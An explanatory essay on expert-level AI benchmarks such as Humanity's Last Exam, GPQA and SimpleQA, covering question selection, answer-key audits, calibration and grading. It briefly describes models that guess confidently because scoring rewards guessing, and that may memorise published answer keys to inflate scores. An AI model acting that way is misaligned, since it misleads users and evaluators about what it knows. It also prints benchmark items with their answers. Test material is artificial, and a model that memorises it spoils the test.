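# Expert-Level AI Benchmarks and the Detection of Confident Errors

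## Expert-level questions, short-fact questions and confident errors

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) under the same conditions to compare their results. For several years, one of the most common was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition and religion to international law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and most models of the time did little better. The best, OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 43.9%. MMLU's creators estimated that specialists would score about 89.8%.

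Four years later the leading models had roughly caught up. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 88% in mid-2024, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a 2026 paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports top scores above 90%. When scores are this high, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model knows more than another. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of the questions by hand in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong reference answer, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling. MMLU has reached what researchers call *saturation*, where the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

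The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, made Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in response. HLE is an *expert-level benchmark*, a fixed set of questions that specialists write and that normally need graduate training or rare knowledge to answer. Its 2,500 questions cover over a hundred subjects and are all *closed-ended*, meaning that each has one agreed answer that a marker can call right or wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, which did so well on MMLU, answered 2.7% correctly. That score is low partly because the organisers removed questions that models of the day could already answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the record in February 2026 as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

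Other test makers measured recall with *short-fact benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that each have one brief fact for an answer, such as a name, date or number. The two most relevant here are SimpleQA, from OpenAI, and AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of the firms that build them. These benchmarks also become saturated. OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be harder than TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two older sets that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis has since had to remove saturated questions from AA-Omniscience.

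### The vocabulary of marking

One question from *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced the benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), illustrates most of the terms. It is about the higher heating value of coal coke, which is roughly the heat a given weight of this coal-derived fuel gives off when it burns. The model must answer in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

The *answer key* is the list of reference answers used to mark a model's answers. For this question, the reference answer is 24.8. The *grader*, usually another language model, checks whether a reply matches the key. It would accept "24.8" or "24.8 million Btu" but mark 28.0 as wrong. *Accuracy* is the share of all the questions that the model answers correctly, so a model with 750 right answers out of 3,000 has an accuracy of 25%.

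A model can signal doubt through *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for instance by replying that it cannot give the exact value without a reference table. It can also give a low *stated confidence*, which is its estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the probability that its answer is right, as in "24.8, and I am 60% sure". HLE's standard prompt requires a stated confidence with every answer. AA-Omniscience relies on abstention, and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

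*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. A model that gives 75% confidence for each of 200 answers is perfectly calibrated at that level if 150 are correct, and badly overconfident if only 40 are. A *confident error* is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence, such as "28.0, and I am 95% sure".

Calibration is measured over many answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model will make some confident errors. When it states 95% confidence, it will be wrong about one time in twenty. Confident errors indicate poor calibration only when they occur far more often than the stated confidence implies.

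### Why a confident error costs more than a gap

Suppose an engineer needs the heating value of coke to work out how much fuel a furnace will burn. If the model abstains, the engineer loses a few minutes looking the number up. If the model answers 28.0 with no sign of doubt, the engineer may well use that number and overestimate the energy in each ton by about 13%.

A little arithmetic shows what the difference depends on. Let *s* be the cost of finding the answer elsewhere, *H* the harm of acting on a wrong one, and *d* the chance that the reader catches the error before acting. An abstention costs *s*. A confident error costs *s* if the reader catches it and *H* if not, which comes on average to *d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *H*. Subtract the first cost from the second and what remains is

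(1 − *d*) × (*H* − *s*).

An error does more harm than a gap if acting on a wrong answer is worse than looking it up, and the difference grows as *d*, the share of errors the reader catches, falls. With *s* = 1 and *H* = 100, the average extra harm per error is about 5 for a reader who catches 95% of errors and about 94 for one who catches 5%.

Expert-level questions are likely to have the lowest *d*. Few people would notice a wrong step in a proof about random processes, while most would notice a wrong capital of France. High stated confidence probably lowers *d* further, since a reader who sees 95% has less reason to check than one who sees 30%. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of abstaining, because it assumes that the answer can be found elsewhere with modest effort. For a hard research question, *s* may be the effort of finding a specialist, or there may be nobody to ask.

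Jackson and colleagues focus on incentives. On most benchmarks a blank earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a point, so a model does best by always guessing, and developers who train towards such scores reinforce the habit. They therefore deduct points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. They argue for changing how tests are scored, but do not measure how often readers come to harm.

### The two kinds of test compared

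| | Expert-level benchmark | Short-fact benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer comes from | A derivation, or knowledge that few people hold | A published source that states it outright |
| What skill it needs | Usually several steps of reasoning, all of them correct | Recall of one name, date or number |
| Whether a web search finds it | Seldom; HLE's rules exclude questions that a quick search answers | Usually |
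| Who can check it | A specialist in the subject, and sometimes not even a specialist | A careful reader with a search engine |
| What a wrong answer reveals | Often a failed chain of reasoning that still looks sound | A missing fact |

Some evidence supports the row on checking. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a check of SimpleQA in which another annotator, who had not seen the answer key, answered 1,000 finished questions. These answers agreed with the key 94.4% of the time. The annotators were generalists who did not need a degree in the subject of each question.

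HLE has proved much harder to check. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed its questions, reference answers and worked solutions one by one. The reviewers could fully confirm only about half of the reference answers in the subset they judged problematic. They marked others as wrong and a sizeable share as "uncertain". These proportions do not apply to HLE as a whole, because the subset is its worst part. Still, the reviewers had the official answers and reasoning to work from, while an ordinary chatbot user has only the model's reply.

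### A derivation beside a fact

Phan and colleagues print several sample questions from HLE. One of them, from a contributor at Queen Mary University of London, is about graphs, which in mathematics are collections of points (vertices) and lines (edges) that join pairs of points. A random process sits on one edge at a time and labels its two ends 0 and 1. At each step it picks one of the labels by a fair coin toss, leaves the other end where it is, and moves the chosen end to a random neighbour of the end that stayed. The model has to say for which class of graphs this process always settles into visiting every labelled edge equally often, whatever edge it starts from. There are five options:

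- A: all non-bipartite regular graphs
- B: all connected cubic graphs
- C: all connected graphs
- D: all connected non-bipartite graphs
- E: all connected bipartite graphs

A graph is connected if a path leads from any vertex to any other. It is regular if every vertex has the same number of neighbours, and cubic if that number is three. It is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two sets so that every edge runs from one set to the other.

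The paper prints the question without its answer, which can be found in three steps. First, if the end that stays has *k* neighbours, any particular move has probability 1/2 × 1/*k*, and so does the reverse move, because the same end stays. A uniform distribution over labelled edges therefore stays uniform on any graph. Second, the moving end may land where it already was, so the process cannot get stuck in a periodic cycle. Third, the process must be able to get from every labelled edge to every other. This is impossible if the graph is disconnected. It is also impossible if the graph is bipartite, because the end labelled 0 always moves to a neighbour of a neighbour and so stays on its own side, which means the process can never reach the same edge with its labels swapped. A connected graph that is not bipartite contains a loop with an odd number of edges, and going round that loop swaps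 the labels, so every labelled edge can be reached and the answer is D.

There are at least two respectable-looking ways to get this wrong. The better-known random walk moves from vertex to vertex, and it spends time at each vertex in proportion to the number of neighbours. It therefore visits all vertices equally often only if the graph is regular. A model that recalls this result may choose A and back the choice with a paragraph in which every sentence about random walks is true. The mistake is that the states here are edges, not vertices. (Option A fails anyway, because it admits two separate triangles.)

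The other route is more treacherous because the error looks like a formality. A model could carry out the first two steps correctly, write that a connected graph lets the process reach every state, and choose C. That claim is false for a graph with a single edge, where each end has only one neighbour and nothing ever moves. To catch the error, a reader has to know roughly what the proof should contain and question the line that seems least doubtful. A model could also guess among the five options, with a one-in-five chance of being right. Because the grader compares only final answers, a correct guess of D would score the same as a proof.

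SimpleQA includes a short-fact question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, gave it to Michio Sugeno. A model can't work out that name by reasoning, so if it didn't learn the name in training, its best reply is to abstain. If it answers anyway, it will probably give another name, perhaps the winner from another year or a more famous researcher in the same field. The wording wouldn't reveal the error, since the right answer is also just a name. But there are no intermediate steps to check, so a reader with no background in engineering can quickly find the error by looking up the award's list of winners.

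### Where the line blurs

Another of the printed HLE samples, unlike the one about graphs, depends on a little-known fact. Hummingbirds have a pair of small oval bones, called sesamoids, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The model must give the number of paired tendons that one of these bones supports. That number cannot be deduced from general anatomy, and hardly anyone knows it except people who have dissected the bird or read the right specialist paper. A model could write several paragraphs about muscle forces before giving a wrong count, but the cause of the error would still be a missing fact.

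AA-Omniscience has a question of nearly the same form, on how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult men. If anything, it leaves more room for reasoning, because a model that knows the main arteries of the region could list and count them. A reader would struggle to tell from the form alone which of the two questions came from the expert-level set. They differ in how many people know the answer and how easily anyone else can look it up.

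HLE's rules allowed contributors to submit such questions, including trivia, precise historical details and local customs, provided that the answer was unambiguous and a simple search would not find it. Live Science gives an example: who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology? To answer, a model has to recall several facts in sequence, from Jason to his mother and back through her family. Ancient writers disagree about who his mother was, so the model also has to judge which tradition the question follows. Scale AI describes the exam on its research site, Scale Labs, as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge.

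A single accuracy figure for HLE therefore mixes failures of reasoning with gaps in knowledge. HLE-Diamond, a revised version with 1,000 questions, labels 500 as reasoning questions and 500 as knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* provides for a score on each half as well as an overall score, which helps distinguish a model that reasons well but lacks knowledge from one with the opposite problem. However, a question like the one about Jason's family could reasonably fit both labels.

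## Writing and selecting expert-level questions

HLE has questions on both random walks and hummingbird tendons because its organisers held an open contest instead of commissioning questions subject by subject. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety crowdsourced questions through the autumn of 2024, offered prizes for the best, and filtered the submissions. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Phan and colleagues list affiliations including CERN, the Mayo Clinic, a high school, and a honey and beekeeping consultancy.

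*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the HLE paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, and Scale Labs between them give the number of questions left at each stage:

| Stage | Questions left | What a question needed to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Over 70,000 | |
| Model filter | About 13,000 | Current models answer it wrongly |
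| First expert review | About 6,000 | Reviewers rate it well, often after revisions |
| Second expert review | 2,700 public, plus a private set | Organisers and selected reviewers approve it |
| Bug bounty and search audit | 2,500 public | Nobody finds a serious error, and a web search does not easily turn up the answer |

Phan and colleagues reported 3,000 questions in the first version of their paper, in January 2025, so older accounts of the exam may use that number. Of the final 2,500 questions, 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options each, and the rest require an exact short answer. About 14% include an image that the model has to understand.

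### Prizes and rules

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. More than 2,500 questions were accepted, so co-authorship was the only reward for most of them.

Organisers can instead choose the writers and pay them for their time, which lets the organisers control the balance of subjects and train the writers. But a contest reaches specialists the organisers would not have thought to hire. One of HLE's published sample questions asks for a translation of a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script. Another asks about the syllables in a verse of the Psalms and depends on recent research into how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew.

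The resulting exam is weighted towards mathematics, which supplies 41% of the questions. Engineering supplies 4%, and the humanities and social sciences together supply 9%. This imbalance is partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted hard mathematics as a test of reasoning. But the rules probably also favoured mathematicians, who can produce short, indisputable answers more easily than historians can.

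Prizes also reward questions that defeat the models, whether or not the questions are good. The organisers seem to have expected some abuse. They gave reviewers a "discard" score that covered spam and an "unsure" score for suspicious-looking submitters. They later treated an author's low acceptance rate as a warning sign.

Every question had to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and not searchable. It also had to be original, or at least a non-trivial synthesis of published work. Contributors had to supply the answer, a detailed solution, and their name and affiliation. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

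Two of these aims conflict. The organisers accepted questions from unpublished research, and some depend on what a contributor learned from hands-on experiments. Models can't look up these answers, and outside reviewers can't easily check them. The *Nature* paper acknowledges this difficulty and defends the choice as a way to test knowledge that isn't readily available online.

### The model filter

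A *model filter* rejects a proposed question if current models already answer it correctly. HLE's filter worked like this:

1. The contributor entered the question and its answer on the project's website.
2. Four models tried it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview tried it too.
3. A grader, also GPT-4o, compared the replies with the contributor's answer.
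4. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right.

The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. Suppose six models guess independently and at random on a question with five options. The chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so a rule requiring all six to fail would reject roughly three-quarters of the questions that no model can answer. Allowing one correct guess raises the chance of passing to about 66%. But the looser rule also admits questions that one of the models can answer.

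Luck can also let a question through the filter. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a model that solves a problem half the time may happen to fail it when the filter runs. Phan and colleagues give this as one reason why models later scored above zero on a set meant to contain only questions they would fail. They kept such questions and warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

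Contributors could also rework a question, and the guidelines encouraged them to change details such as the number of options if a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The figure of 70,000 counts attempts, so it may include several tries at the same question. Repeated tries make it easier for a moderately difficult question to pass the screening.

A model filter's main advantage is that it is fast and cheap enough to run 70,000 times. It also guarantees some room for improvement at launch, which matters if the benchmark is meant to replace a saturated one. But it measures difficulty only for the models in the filter, and that difficulty declines over time. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety updated HLE-Rolling, a continually revised edition of the exam, replacing some questions that had become easy with harder ones from the held-out set. Selecting for failure also makes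 the models in the filter look more overconfident than they would on an ordinary exam.

A model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to expertise. It may lack a calculator, or the contributor may have typed the formulas badly. According to the reviewers' instructions, models often get a question right once someone improves its formatting. A question with a wrong reference answer will usually pass the filter too, since a model that solves it correctly will appear to have failed. People therefore need to check the questions that pass.

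### Expert review in three to five minutes

The reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields, and Scale AI recruited them through Outlier, its platform for expert annotators. They chose submissions in their own subjects, and each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) and wrote comments for the contributor.

Much of their advice was about form. They asked contributors to define unusual jargon, round numerical answers to two or three decimal places, use text instead of images where possible, and add "as of 2024" to questions about law, because laws change. They also allowed a handful of questions on film, television and riddles, and chess problems if they were hard enough.

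The organisers chose the second-round reviewers from those who had given the most careful feedback in the first round. They read the earlier comments and used a new scale from 0 to 6, with a separate score for questions that were easy even though models had failed them. That score also covered artificial difficulty, such as a long calculation that anyone could do with a computer. The organisers then chose the final questions.

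According to the instructions, a review takes an estimated three to five minutes. For 13,000 questions with one to three reviews each, that is 650 to 3,250 hours, which is a lot of skilled work but very little per question. Reviewers were supposed to check whether the answer made sense, but could skip this if they lacked the background or solving the problem would take more than five minutes. Many HLE questions would take far longer to solve. The reviews are therefore decent evidence that a question is hard, clear and properly formed, but weak evidence that its answer is correct.

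### Finding the searchable questions

It is hard to tell from reading a question whether its answer is online, so after the release the organisers used models to identify searchable questions. They gave questions to models with and without web search, using search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini along with Perplexity's Sonar models. If a model failed without search and succeeded with it, they marked the question as potentially searchable. A person then audited each marked question and removed it if a web search easily found the answer.

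Comparing a model's answers with and without search helps separate what it learned in training from what it can look up. If the model answers correctly both times, it may have learned the answer in training. If it fails both times, either the answer is not online or the model did not find it. If only the version with search succeeds, it most likely found the answer online.

A person had to check because the second reply may have been correct for other reasons. It may have been a lucky guess, or the search may have supplied a definition or a theorem and left most of the reasoning to the model. HLE's rules allow questions where a search helps in this way, and even questions whose answer appears in a research paper or a book.

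The audit could catch only questions whose answers those models could find in early 2025. A more persistent search agent might now find an answer in the appendix of a thesis. The exam and its answers are also online, so a model taking it with web access could in principle come across them. The *Nature* paper reports that models scored about the same before and after the audit. This supports comparisons with earlier scores, but it does not show that the audit found every searchable question.

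The organisers filled some of the gaps from a backup pool. They also removed errors that the public reported through a bug bounty, which closed on March 21, 2025, and finalised the set at 2,500 questions on April 3.

### GPQA and the human filter

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues took a different approach with GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", by giving people each question to find out whether it was hard. The benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

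After a specialist wrote a question, two other specialists in the same field tried to answer it. Three non-experts with advanced training in other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access. The non-experts received bonuses for correct answers and averaged more than 35 minutes per question. The specialists got 65% right and the non-experts 34%.

Both figures include lucky guesses. If people either know an answer or pick one of the four options at random, a score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, because 12% plus a quarter of the remaining 88% is 34%. The same calculation gives about 53% for the specialists, so half an hour with a search engine did not make up for a lack of training in the subject.

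The method also tests the answers, because agreement from a specialist who has not seen the key is evidence that the question has one correct answer. When the specialist disagrees, either the specialist or the writer may be wrong. Specialists acknowledged their own mistakes in about a quarter of the disagreements, and allowing for those mistakes raises agreement from 65% to 74%.

The 198-question Diamond subset of GPQA contains only questions that most non-experts got wrong. Both specialists also had to answer correctly, or one had to answer correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* describes the subset using the specialist and non-expert scores of 65% and 34%, but these are for the complete set. Specialists must have scored higher on Diamond, since its questions were selected partly because specialists had answered them correctly.

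This evidence is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, or about $200 per question, because each question took roughly two hours of work at almost $100 an hour. At that rate, testing all 13,000 questions that passed HLE's model filter would have cost about $2.6 million. HLE's approach produced far more questions over a much wider range of subjects, but the HLE paper gives no expert and non-expert scores to compare with GPQA's. The claim that HLE's questions are expert-level therefore depends on the contributors' credentials and the reviewers' judgement.

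A human filter still measures what people find hard, but it can't keep a test hard for models. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. By late 2026, the top score on Diamond was 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. That difference is about two of the 198 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gap is too small to show which model is better. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, on September 4, 2026, calling it an exceptional evaluation that was now saturated.

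### Public and private questions

HLE's organisers published most of their questions and kept others private. Publication lets any researcher run the exam and inspect the answers, and the bug bounty depended on it. But published questions can also end up in training data, accidentally or deliberately, and a model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately in its main results, because their developers had access to the questions.

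The private set should reveal such memorisation. If its questions are as hard as the public ones, a model that has merely learned the public answers will do worse on it. But a small gap is weak evidence of memorisation. If the private set had 500 questions and a model answered about 45% of each set correctly, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly five percentage points, so a modest amount of memorisation would go unnoticed.

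Scale Labs does not report any scores on the private set, so outsiders can't yet make even this rough comparison. After the launch, the organisers built a second private set for future use from thousands of late submissions. Moving held-out questions into HLE-Rolling makes the exam harder but uses up questions that could have served as a check.

Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40% in the September update that removed GPQA, to make the results harder to game. However, outsiders have to trust the company about the quality of questions they cannot see. The index still includes a public expert-level test, HLE-Diamond, which has 10% of the weight in the November 2026 version.

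### What short answers leave out

HLE's reviewers gave a score of 0 to questions that began "Give a proof of" or "Explain why". A program can compare two numbers or names cheaply and fairly consistently, while marking a proof or a theory takes expert judgement. Requiring short answers made it practical to test dozens of models on 2,500 questions, but it restricts which questions the exam can include.

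One of the printed chemistry questions is about a reaction in which heat makes a chain-like molecule fold into several rings, in three steps. The required answer is only a label for each step, in a set notation. It leaves out why the steps happen in that order and what evidence supports the account, which a chemist might want to know. As with the graph question, a model could get full marks without understanding the problem, here by remembering the labels from a textbook.

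In some fields, contributors could not find questions with indisputable answers, so they sometimes wrote multiple-choice questions that asked for the most plausible option. These questions are closer to real research, where evidence often favours one explanation without proving it. They also confused some outside reviewers, who looked for a source that would settle the question when their task was to compare the options.

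The people who prepare HLE's questions also do part of a researcher's work in advance. They choose the problem, state it precisely and make sure it has an answer, so a model taking the exam never has to notice that a question is badly posed or that nobody knows the answer.

HLE states that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own or was artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. Its makers hope the exam will speed up the move to more open-ended tests.

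Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) goes further and calls the familiar format obsolete, meaning text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that human experts can do within several hours. It suggests that test makers give up at least one of these features by using more images, setting longer tasks, accepting work that is hard to mark, or posing problems that no human has solved.

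Adding images to questions seems to be the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. HLE's image questions are a small step in this direction. Work that is hard to mark needs judges, and Epoch AI suggests finding them where people already assess each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'.

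Epoch AI still sees a use for reasoning tests. When a model fails at a long practical task, a narrower test can help show whether poor reasoning was the cause.

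## Checking the answer key and the grader

HLE's reviewers could approve a question without working through its solution, so other people have to find the errors in the answer key. Few people can do this for the hardest questions. If the key gave the wrong number of tendons in a hummingbird's tail, the error might remain until one of the few anatomists who could spot it read the question and reported it.

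Wrong answer keys are a particular problem for anyone studying confident errors, because they can make a model look overconfident when it is right. If a model works out the right answer and states 95% confidence, but the contributor's key is wrong, the results will show a confident error.

### How the model filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. The models in the filter can solve 80% of the questions. Of the 950 questions with correct keys, the filter rejects the 760 that the models solve and passes the other 190. Nearly all of the 50 questions with wrong keys also pass, because a model's answer, right or wrong, will rarely match a wrong key. So about 240 questions reach the reviewers, and 21% of them have wrong keys.

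Stronger models make this worse. If they can solve 95% of the questions, only about 48 questions with correct keys pass the filter, fewer than the number with wrong keys. HLE's filter let through fewer than one in five attempts. At that rate, an initial error rate of 3% would become about 16%, though this estimate is rough because contributors could try the same question several times.

The filter removes a question with a wrong key when a model makes the same mistake as the contributor, because the matching answer counts as a success. The wrong keys that remain are therefore mostly ones that models do not reproduce, so later models will lose a mark on them almost every time.

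### FutureHouse's audit and the HLE team's reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. In *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) explains that the auditors compared each official answer with the peer-reviewed literature, using independent specialists and Crow, an AI agent that searches and reads research papers. The literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. Ríos blames the high error rate on the way HLE selected its questions.

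The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure of 29%, or about 93 questions, for answers that were wrong or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

Published papers are an imperfect standard for checking an exam that draws partly on unpublished research. An answer in the key that contradicts the literature may be wrong, or its contributor may have known of newer findings.

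Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Several experts reviewed each question, and the review found disagreement with the official answer on about 18% of the questions. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

To check the public set as a whole, the organisers audited two samples of 300 questions, using reviewers from leading American research universities. Each question's author could reply to any objection. In the first sample, reviewers found common faults, such as open-ended wording and answers that depended on rounding, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the set. The disagreement rate in the second sample was 15.4%, with a sampling margin of about plus or minus four percentage points. That rate is equivalent to about 385 of the 2,500 questions.

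| Audit | Questions | What counts against an answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | The literature contradicts it, or it is misleading | About 29% |
| HLE team, strict count | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| HLE team, main count | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement remains after several experts review it | About 18% |
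| HLE team, all subjects | 300 from the public set | Disagreement remains after the author replies | 15.4% |

The two teams' findings are closer than their headline figures suggest, since the strict count is within a few points of FutureHouse's. They differ mainly over how much weight to give a lone objection. Phan and colleagues report that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that was essential to confirming the answer. That is a good argument for using several reviewers. But letting question authors reply to reviewers may make the estimated error rate too low, because authors have a prize or a co-authorship at stake and may talk reviewers out of valid objections. The audits suggest that perhaps a fifth of the answer keys in these subjects are wrong, and a somewhat smaller share in the exam as a whole.

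### What wrong keys do to a confidence gap

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 200 of which have wrong keys. A model actually answers 80% of the questions correctly, whether the key is right or wrong, and states 90% confidence in every answer. None of its answers match a wrong key.

- On the 800 questions with correct keys, the model gets 640 right and 160 wrong.
- On the 200 questions with wrong keys, it gets 160 right and 40 wrong, but the grader marks all 200 as wrong.

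The grader therefore marks 640 answers right and 360 wrong. Of those 360, 160 (44%) are correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The model's stated confidence of 90% is 10 points above its true accuracy, but 26 points above its measured accuracy of 64%.

More generally, let *a* be the true accuracy, *c* the stated confidence and *e* the share of wrong keys. The measured accuracy is *a* × (1 − *e*), and the measured gap is

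(*c* − *a*) + *a* × *e*.

The last term is what the wrong keys add. It grows with the model's true accuracy, so a fault that hardly matters for a weak model can dominate the results of a strong one. With 200 wrong keys in 1,000:

| True accuracy | Marked right | Marked wrong | Correct answers marked wrong | Share of marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 840 | 40 | 5% |
| 40% | 320 | 680 | 80 | 12% |
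| 80% | 640 | 360 | 160 | 44% |
| 95% | 760 | 240 | 190 | 79% |
| 100% | 800 | 200 | 200 | 100% |

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on HLE, so even if 20% of the answer keys were wrong, they would have added less than one point to the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Wrong keys therefore don't explain the exam's early evidence of overconfidence. When a model scores 60% or 70% on the same questions, its confident errors need much closer checking.

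### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

*HLE-Verified*, by a team at Alibaba, measured this effect on real models in February 2026. The team had outside specialists judge each question's wording, answer and worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decision, passing 668 questions unchanged.

For questions that seemed repairable, two separate groups of experts each proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose between the proposals or combined them. The corrections had to preserve what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 as "uncertain".

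The total of 668 overstates the number of faults that could affect scores, because some of the repaired questions had faults only in the worked solution. Questions whose wording or answer changed probably make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. This rough estimate comes from the published main results, where, for five of the seven models, the gain in accuracy on the whole text-only exam was 26% of the gain on those questions. The share with wrong answer keys is smaller, because some of the repairs only fixed broken notation.

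One repaired question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The original answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The reviewers changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies, as a medical textbook would confirm.

Another correction is easier to dispute. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts several words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had watched real systems reject a few words could reasonably defend the original answer.

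The table compares results before and after the repairs. Calibration error here summarizes the gap between confidence and accuracy, and 0 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy, whole exam | Calibration error, whole exam | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
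| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

The repairs removed about a fifth of GPT-5.2's calibration error. Faulty questions had exaggerated the models' overconfidence but were not its main cause.

The size of the gains is less certain. The team used models to suggest repairs and was more likely to recheck questions that strong models kept failing. Both practices could bias the new keys towards the answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. The team also tested Alibaba's own Qwen models. Qwen3-Max gained 34 points on the revised questions, in the middle of the range, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

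Whether an answer was labeled "uncertain" depended on the reviewers' expertise as well as the difficulty of the question. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers could not settle roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. The team's experts came mainly from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so few of them could judge a question about Palmyrene. The reviewers settled a larger share in mathematics and biology, where they marked more than a third of the answers to questions that failed the first stage as wrong.

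The models' stated confidence was a weak sign of faulty wording. When the team repaired questions with missing or contradictory conditions, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. But confidence can't reveal a wrong answer key for a well-written question, because the model isn't given the key.

### The noise ceiling and the repaired exams

In the worked example, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 80%, because some of the keys are wrong. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*. If every disagreement in the HLE team's final audit came from a wrong key, the original exam would have a noise ceiling of about 85%. A higher score near the ceiling may be a bad sign, since a model can exceed the ceiling only by reproducing wrong answers, for instance because it has memorised the published key.

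HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a test to use when models reach that limit. On the exam's leaderboard page, Phan and colleagues describe the version of September 17, 2026 as the result of a year of cleaning, with internal checks and advice from outside experts. Cleaning tends to raise scores, while the harder questions added in the same revision lower them, so a change in a model's score between versions may have little to do with the model. Anyone who quotes an HLE-Rolling score also needs to give the version.

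Five days later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched HLE-Diamond. Of its 1,000 questions, 27.2% include an image, compared with 14% in the original exam. The before-and-after results from *HLE-Verified* cover only text questions, so they can't be used to judge the quality of HLE-Diamond's image questions.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80% on HLE-Diamond, so at most about a fifth of the questions can still have wrong answer keys, unless the model gave the same wrong answers as the key. A fixed set of questions makes it easier to compare models tested months apart, but any errors will remain until someone issues a new version.

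### Grading by a language model

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader has to decide whether each reply matches it. HLE uses o3-mini, an OpenAI model, as its grader. The model receives the question, the reply and the reference answer. It extracts the final answer from the reply, explains whether it matches the reference answer, gives a yes-or-no verdict, and records the confidence stated in the reply.

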